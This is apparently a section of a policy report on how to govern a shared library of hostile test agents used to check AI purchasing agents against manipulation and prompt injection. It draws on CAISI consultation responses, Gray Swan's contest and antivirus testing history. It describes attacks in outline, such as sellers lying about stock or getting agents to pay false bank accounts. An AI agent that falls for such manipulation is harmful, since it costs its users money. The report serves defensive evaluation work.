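A vendor that fails has an incentive to blame the test. It may argue that the wholesaler's stock record loaded too slowly, or that no real seller behaves like that. Antivirus testing laboratories get similar complaints about the malicious files they use. AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* describes how one laboratory investigates each disputed file before rejecting a vendor's claim. It also publishes the hashes of 20 files that vendors disputed. A hash is a short fingerprint that lets anyone who has the file confirm it's the one in dispute, but it's harmless on its own. A library could publish its rulings similarly,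 and add the transcript if the partner is public.

The computing bill depends on which tests the maintainer pays for. Suppose 40 vendors take part in four rounds a year, each with two scored submissions against 40 held-out sellers and 20 runs per seller. That makes

40 × 4 × 2 × 40 × 20 = 256,000 runs.

At Lambda's estimate of 116,000 tokens per live battle, this comes to about 30 billion tokens a year, or roughly $60,000 at an assumed price of $2 per million. If the maintainer paid for a full test of 11,960 runs for every vendor in every round, it would pay about $444,000. It therefore makes sense for vendors to pay for their own practice on the public set and for the maintainer to pay only for held-out scoring. The maintainer's largest expense would then probably be salaries for the people who write new sellers and settle disputes.

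### What the responses to CAISI proposed

In January 2026, CAISI asked the public how to secure AI agents. Its request in the Federal Register (2026) cited its staff's research on hijacked agents. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that responses were due on 9 March and had to concern agents that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". These include purchasing agents that pay invoices.

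On 17 February, while the request was still open, CAISI announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three parts, which are to support industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies, encourage open-source protocols for agents, and advance research on agent security and identity. A shared library would fit best under the research part.

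In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) summarise more than 80 substantive responses for the Technology Policy Institute. Respondents most often wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new one, but several also wanted shared resources. Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted a public database of AI vulnerabilities, like the CVE list, which gives each known software flaw a number. The Agentic Futures Initiative proposed sharing information through the groups that industries already use to exchange threat warnings.

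Researchers at Princeton proposed protocols for measuring reliability and argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that work 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. To demonstrate even the lower figure with a library, a vendor would need 2,995 clean runs against each seller.

Anthropic (2026) came closest to describing a library's infrastructure. In its response, Anthropic complains that existing benchmarks tend to test models in isolation, and that each realistic security assessment takes custom engineering, so few people do one and the results are hard to compare. It asks for reusable test environments, and for NIST to act as a clearinghouse where companies share good practices and incident data. In its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum also asks for rigorous evaluation frameworks, adversarial testing in highly realistic environments, and guidance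 on how multi-agent systems should interact securely.

The response from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, covers interactions between agents in more depth. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026), in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, recommend testing against attackers that adapt, and want CAISI to stress-test networks of agents to see how failures spread. They also propose a shared taxonomy of anomalous agent behaviour, modelled on MITRE's ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques. It could help a library's curators notice when two vendors report the same failure. But it would mainly classify signs that an agent has gone wrong, such as unusual data transfers, and the curators would still have to work out what the seller did to cause them.

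*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents wanted the government to offer guidance, help companies share information, and promote standards. None of these proposals is for a shared library of partner agents. Keeping a secret set of test agents and scoring commercial products against it would be a much bigger job.

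### Five possible maintainers

The table compares five kinds of organisation that could do it. The entries are rough judgments about a typical organisation of each kind.

| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Funding | Speed | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' consortium | High; members see attacks on their own products | Low | Member fees, fairly secure | Fast when members agree | Competitors that share data need antitrust advice |
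| Government institute | High in security testing, lower in commerce | High towards vendors, low towards politicians | Public money, which a new government can cut | Moderate | Can sign agreements with vendors and keep secrets, but has authority in one country |
| Standards body | Depends on who volunteers | Moderate, with formal rules | Fees | Slow | Strong, since contracts and regulators can cite its standards |
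| University or nonprofit | High in research, uneven in upkeep | High unless vendors fund it | Grants that run out | Fast at first, slower later | Weak; needs a contract with each vendor |
| Commercial evaluator | High | Low if vendors are its clients | Client fees | Fast | Ordinary contracts |

**A developers' consortium** would know the most about current attacks, because its members run the agents that attackers target. One existing candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, which describes itself as an industry-supported nonprofit that draws on its member firms' expertise. But the members would have a conflict of interest, because they would choose the sellers used to score their own products. Even acting in good faith, a committee of eight vendors might come to believe that any seller that beats all eight of their agents is unrealistic.

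A consortium also has to consider antitrust law. CEI (2026), a response from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, notes that US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and didn't open an inquiry into new ones until February 2026. A 2014 policy statement, still in force, treats sharing technical information about cyber threats as generally good for competition. But it defines that information mainly by examples such as malicious web addresses and file hashes, which don't cover an agent such as a seller that lies about its stock. CEI wants the agencies to add AI-specific attacks to the definition and consider a safe harbour to protect companies that cooperate on AI safety and security.

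**A government institute** has no product to sell, and vendors already give some institutes access to unreleased models. Anthropic writes that CAISI has tested several Claude releases in advance under a voluntary agreement, and credits it with expertise that no single laboratory has. (Anthropic was writing to CAISI at the time, so it had some reason to be polite.)

CAISI has also released test code openly. When it was still called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, it published *AgentDojo-Inspect*, which contains the extensions its staff made to AgentDojo for their hijacking experiments. It connects AgentDojo to Inspect, the UK institute's evaluation software, and removes some low-quality tasks. The original AgentDojo project has since adopted most of the bug fixes and the new tasks on bulk data theft, so its users benefit too. However, the entry in the US government's data catalogue lists the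 update frequency as "irregular" and leaves the maintainer field blank. Publishing a checked set of partners every quarter would take much more commitment than releasing code once.

A government maintainer's main conflict of interest is political. According to MeriTalk, the Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025 to emphasise innovation and security, as part of a shift in NIST's work away from evaluating existential risk. Agent security fits the new priorities, but a library would also have to last through the next change. CAISI's initiative aims at US leadership in standards, so a vendor from another country might doubt that its agent would be treated equally.

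Several institutes working together would be more convincing. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea have tried this on a small scale. Baek, Noh and colleagues report in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that the two institutes agreed on 12 office tasks, such as onboarding new employees, and then built separate systems to run them. None of the three agents tested completed every task both correctly and safely.

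The two systems were deliberately different. In the Korean one, the agent called the simulated user as a tool, while in the Singaporean one, the agent and the user took turns. A second system like this would help a library catch faults. If the wholesaler's stock record worked in Singapore but was unreachable in Seoul, the scores would probably differ and someone would investigate. Vendors' official scores would still have to come from one system, because a difference between systems could otherwise be mistaken for a difference between agents. The institutes' tasks had no hostile participants, so the harder question of who would maintain the attacks did not arise.

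**A standards body** could give the library formal procedures for appeals and changes, and courts and customers would recognise its authority. But Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that a technical standard can become a barrier to entry. If NIST chose one company's approach to agent identity, everyone else would have to build for it. They also say voluntary standards seldom remain voluntary, because courts, insurers and government buyers start to treat them as the measure of reasonable care. A library that accepts only agents with one kind of signed identity could also lock out competitors. Wallsten and Oh Lam don't think any company can currently capture the process, since the respondents come from many parts of the market.

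Standards bodies are also slow. Anthropic argues that industry-backed foundations can do the same job faster, and cites its own Model Context Protocol. It released the protocol in late 2024, saw wide adoption within months, and donated it to the Linux Foundation less than a year after the release. But companies adopt a protocol because it makes their products more useful, and they may be slower to adopt a test that makes their products look bad.

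The antivirus industry has a testing standards body, AMTSO, whose members include both vendors and testers. *The (testing) world turned upside down* (2017) describes its "painful evolution" into a source of testing guidelines and, less reliably, a mediator between the two groups. The maintainer of a shared agent library shouldn't expect disputes to be any easier to settle.

**A university or nonprofit** can be independent of vendors and is usually willing to publish its methods. Researchers at ETH Zurich created AgentDojo, and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, has sponsored contests for agents that have to work with unfamiliar partners. Long-term maintenance is difficult because universities reward new papers far more than corrections to old test sets, and students graduate. The main conflict of interest arises if the money comes from vendors whose agents the library is used to score.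 A sensible minimum would be the policy of CNAS, a think tank that keeps sole editorial control of its work and names its donors every year, as Hayum and colleagues note at the end of their response.

**A commercial evaluator** already has the staff, the software and a reason to work quickly, but it also earns money from the companies it scores. Gray Swan's report on its competition, by Dziemian, ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration of the company's testing and monitoring products. The UK institute and several laboratories sponsored the competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta among those that helped design the scenarios, and all four had models in the contest. It doesn't name Google among the designers, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst result.

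Nothing suggests that this affected the ranking, and participants saw only anonymised model names, which is a safeguard. But a vendor that does badly in such a test can still ask who chose the scenarios. Irregular's faulty environments show that even a specialist company needs someone else to check its work.

No candidate is well suited to all six duties, so dividing them would be better. A nonprofit could own the public set and publish each version, with vendors as advisers. Two government institutes in different countries could each hold the hidden partners. Commercial evaluators could run the tests, provided their fees come from a common fund and a vendor can't choose its own evaluator. This arrangement would be slower than using a single company and would require more legal work, but an organisation that wanted to favour one vendor would have to persuade or deceive at least one other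 organisation.

### Open partners and hidden ones

When a partner is open, outsiders can check that the stock record works, researchers can repeat a vendor's result, and a five-person company can start testing without asking permission. But vendors can also train their agents on it, and criminals can download it. The risk from criminals depends on the partner. A script for a seller that lies about its stock would teach a fraudster very little, but a model trained until it can reliably make purchasing agents overpay is something a fraudster could use directly.

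Hidden partners avoid most of this, but everyone has to trust a score they can't examine. A hidden seller might be broken, or the maintainer might have made it easier just before a favoured client's test.

Before each round, the maintainer can publish a hash of every hidden partner. When it later retires a partner and releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the partner hasn't changed since. A matching hash doesn't show that the partner was a fair test, so a second organisation with access to the full set should also rerun a sample of the results.

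Gray Swan's release is the best current example of access by tiers.

| Who | What they can get |
|---|---|
| Anyone | The scenarios and judging system without the attack texts, plus 95 successful attacks on an open-weight Qwen model |
| A participating laboratory | The attack data on its own models and on open-weight models |
| The UK and US institutes | The full dataset, with which they can run the whole benchmark themselves |
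| Anyone who asks | An evaluation on the full benchmark |

Gray Swan chose those 95 attacks because they failed on every closed model in the contest, which made them fairly safe to publish. An agent built on one of those models would be expected to pass, so the attacks are nearly useless for testing it. They make up only about 1% of the 8,648 successful attacks. The public can therefore learn how the test works, but not much about how well a commercial agent would do on it.

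The rule for laboratories also has a drawback. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 were the ones most likely to work on other companies' models, but under these terms Anthropic receives them and its competitors don't, so those companies can't train against them. Dziemian explains that withholding these attacks protects the benchmark, since nobody can train on all of it. A library would face the same choice with a hidden seller that beats almost everyone, and should warn all the vendors if customers are likely to lose money.

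These tiers also suit model developers better than companies that build agents on those models. If the vendor of our purchasing agent uses someone else's model, it wouldn't get the data that laboratories receive, so it would have to rely on the public kit or ask for an evaluation. A library for agent vendors needs a tier in between, where registered vendors can test their agents over the internet against live partners hosted on the maintainer's machines. Each vendor would get transcripts of its own runs but not the sellers' instructions or model files.

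The maintainer would then have to decide whom to register. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security considerations for artificial intelligence agents*, another response to CAISI, discusses a similar problem with access to AI that has powerful hacking abilities. It objects that each laboratory currently runs its own programme with unclear criteria, and that approval from one doesn't count with another. It recommends standard credentials based on traits such as traceability, expertise and internal controls. The maintainer of a shared library could use a lighter version, asking vendors for a verified company identity and a named person responsible, and checking internal controls only for those who want to hold trained attackers themselves. Requiring every vendor to have a security department would exclude most of the small companies that need a shared library.

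### The WildList

The antivirus industry maintained a shared test collection for many years. The researcher Joe Wells started the WildList in July 1993, according to Kaspersky. It listed viruses that were spreading among users, not the thousands that existed only in researchers' collections.

Virus Bulletin's *The WildList* (1995) names its contributors alongside their organisations and products. Most worked for the companies whose products the list would be used to test, including Eugene Kaspersky for AVP, Dave Chess for IBM AntiVirus and Fridrik Skulason for F-Prot. At least one contributor had no product. The maintainers removed any virus that nobody had reported for over a year.

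According to Cyren, a security company whose employee was one of the reporters, a sample had to replicate and come from a real customer to qualify. If two or more reporters submitted the same sample, it went on the next month's list. Virus Bulletin's *WildLists* explains that testers then expected a good product to detect everything on the list.

These rules kept out viruses found only in laboratories and made it hard for one company to add a virus that only its own product could detect. But the process was slow. Enex TestLab (2011), an independent tester, put the typical sample's age at about a month when the list came out. It also reported a widespread belief that vendors held samples back until their own products could detect them. As early as 1999, Bontchev's *The WildList* counted missing samples and slowness among the list's faults. The paper was so controversial that the conference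 left it out of its printed proceedings, according to AV-Test's *The WildList is dead, long live the WildList* (2007).

In 2007, testers and vendors met in Reykjavik to discuss antivirus testing. Abrams (2007), who worked for the vendor Eset, reported nearly unanimous agreement there that the WildList no longer measured how well a product protected its users. Harley and Lee's *Call of the WildList* summarises the objections. The list covered only malware that copies itself, which had become a small part of all malware. Validation took too long, and participants had access to the samples that testers would use.

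Vendors nevertheless kept using it. AV-Comparatives' *The “undead” WildList* reports that most of the vendors' technical staff in Reykjavik admitted the list was so popular because the tests were easy to pass and a 100% score was good for marketing. The same could easily happen to a library of dishonest sellers. Once all vendors had learned to pass, they would have little reason to ask for harder sellers, which is a good argument against letting them control when the maintainer retires a seller.

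After the WildList ended, AMTSO replaced it with the ThreatList. AMTSO says that volunteers manage the list under a board elected by its contributors, and that any company, institution or individual who meets the requirements can take part. Open entry is an improvement, since AV-Comparatives suspected that some vendors had failed WildList tests partly because they never received the samples. But through the board, contributors still oversee a collection that may be used to test their own products.

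The two-reporter rule wouldn't transfer well to partner agents. A virus is a file, so two companies can tell that they have the same one, which is much harder with two conversations. The rule would also exclude many real attacks. Suppose ten vendors each have a 10% chance of noticing a particular trick in a given month, independently of one another. The chance that at least one notices is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%,

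but the chance that at least two do is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 26%.

A seller that targets a single vendor's agent might never qualify. Accepting one report would be better if the maintainer can reproduce the attack, because reproducing it also guards against invented or mistaken reports.

The expectation of a perfect score doesn't carry over from antivirus testing either. An antivirus company could add detection for each listed virus to its product and be fairly sure of catching that file again. An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so a perfect score on a library might only mean that the vendor did too few runs.

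### PROTOS

The University of Oulu in Finland gave its PROTOS test suites to vendors before publishing them. The suites were collections of malformed network messages, which a tester sends to a program to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. Early access let vendors repair their products before attackers saw the messages. After publication, anyone could run the same tests, so nobody had to trust results they couldn't check.

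This model is attractive for the library's scripted sellers, which also send fixed messages, but less suitable for sellers that improvise. When a programmer fixes the code that mishandles a malformed message, the message becomes harmless, and the vendor can confirm this by resending it. Hayum and colleagues point out that developers can't repair an agent so precisely, and that even after retraining they can't easily confirm that a weakness is gone or that the fix works in other contexts. A vendor might block the wholesaler's story about a delayed shipment and still fall for one about a warehouse fire. If the maintainer then published the seller, attackers would get a starting point for attacks that still work.

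If the weakness is in the model, the purchasing agent's vendor can't repair it directly and has to wait for the model's developer or build a check around it. The maintainer should therefore tell both companies at the same time. When the waiting period ends, the maintainer might publish a description of the trick and a simple scripted version, but keep the most effective trained seller in a restricted tier.

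### Why a vendor would report its own failure

Suppose a seller persuades a vendor's purchasing agent to send $6,000 to a false bank account. The vendor can fix the problem quietly, or fix it and give the attack to the library. Reporting the attack helps competitors and may embarrass the vendor if customers find out. The vendor's lawyers may also worry that the report would be evidence that it knew about the flaw. Most vendors would probably keep quiet unless the library's rules made reporting more attractive.

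An embargo addresses the most immediate fear, that others will use the attack before the vendor has fixed it. The vendor reports the attack at once, and the maintainer keeps it secret for a fixed period, say six weeks. If the curators need six weeks to prepare a version anyway, the embargo needn't delay the release, because they can reproduce the attack and write its honest counterpart in that time. The embargo should end on a set date even if the vendor hasn't finished its fix, or a slow vendor could keep an attack out of the library for years. It should end early if other companies' customers are already losing money.

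An embargo doesn't remove the advantage that people suspected in the WildList. By the time the seller enters the library, the vendor that reported it has had six weeks to prepare for it that its competitors haven't had. The maintainer can give every vendor the details when the seller enters and leave it out of the headline score for that version. The seller then becomes a practice partner, because a hidden test isn't fair if one vendor already knows it. The hidden set loses a useful source and has to come from contests, automated search and the maintainer's own staff.

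Credit is a smaller incentive and has to work differently than it did on the WildList. In 1995, reporting a virus didn't imply that the reporter's product had missed it, so contributors had little to lose by being named, but a vendor that reports a dishonest seller has often been its victim. The library could credit each vendor for the total number of attacks it contributed in a year, including those it found in its own testing, without disclosing which products the attacks worked against. Individual researchers should be able to be credited by name for specific partners if they want.

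Reciprocal access is probably the strongest incentive to contribute. If 20 vendors each contribute two useful attacks a quarter, each receives 38 that it didn't have. But if everyone gets the attacks regardless, a 21st vendor that contributes nothing gets all 40, and some vendors will choose to contribute nothing. The library could therefore give new attacks to contributors early and to everyone else when the next version comes out, though urgent warnings should go to everybody immediately. Only attacks that survive vetting should count as contributions, because otherwise vendors will submit ten variants of the same trick.

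This rule is hard on small vendors, who may see very few attacks. They should be able to earn early access in other ways, such as building honest sellers, reproducing other people's reports or finding faults in the scenarios. The library will always need this work, though it is less exciting than finding attacks.

Contests avoid much of the problem because outsiders find the attacks, so vendors don't have to disclose weaknesses themselves. In Gray Swan's competition, sponsoring laboratories agreed to have their models attacked in public alongside their competitors', in return for data they could use to train defences. Every model failed at least sometimes, so failure alone didn't make any company stand out. A library could offer agent vendors the same deal and ask them to sign up before anyone knows whose agent will do worst.
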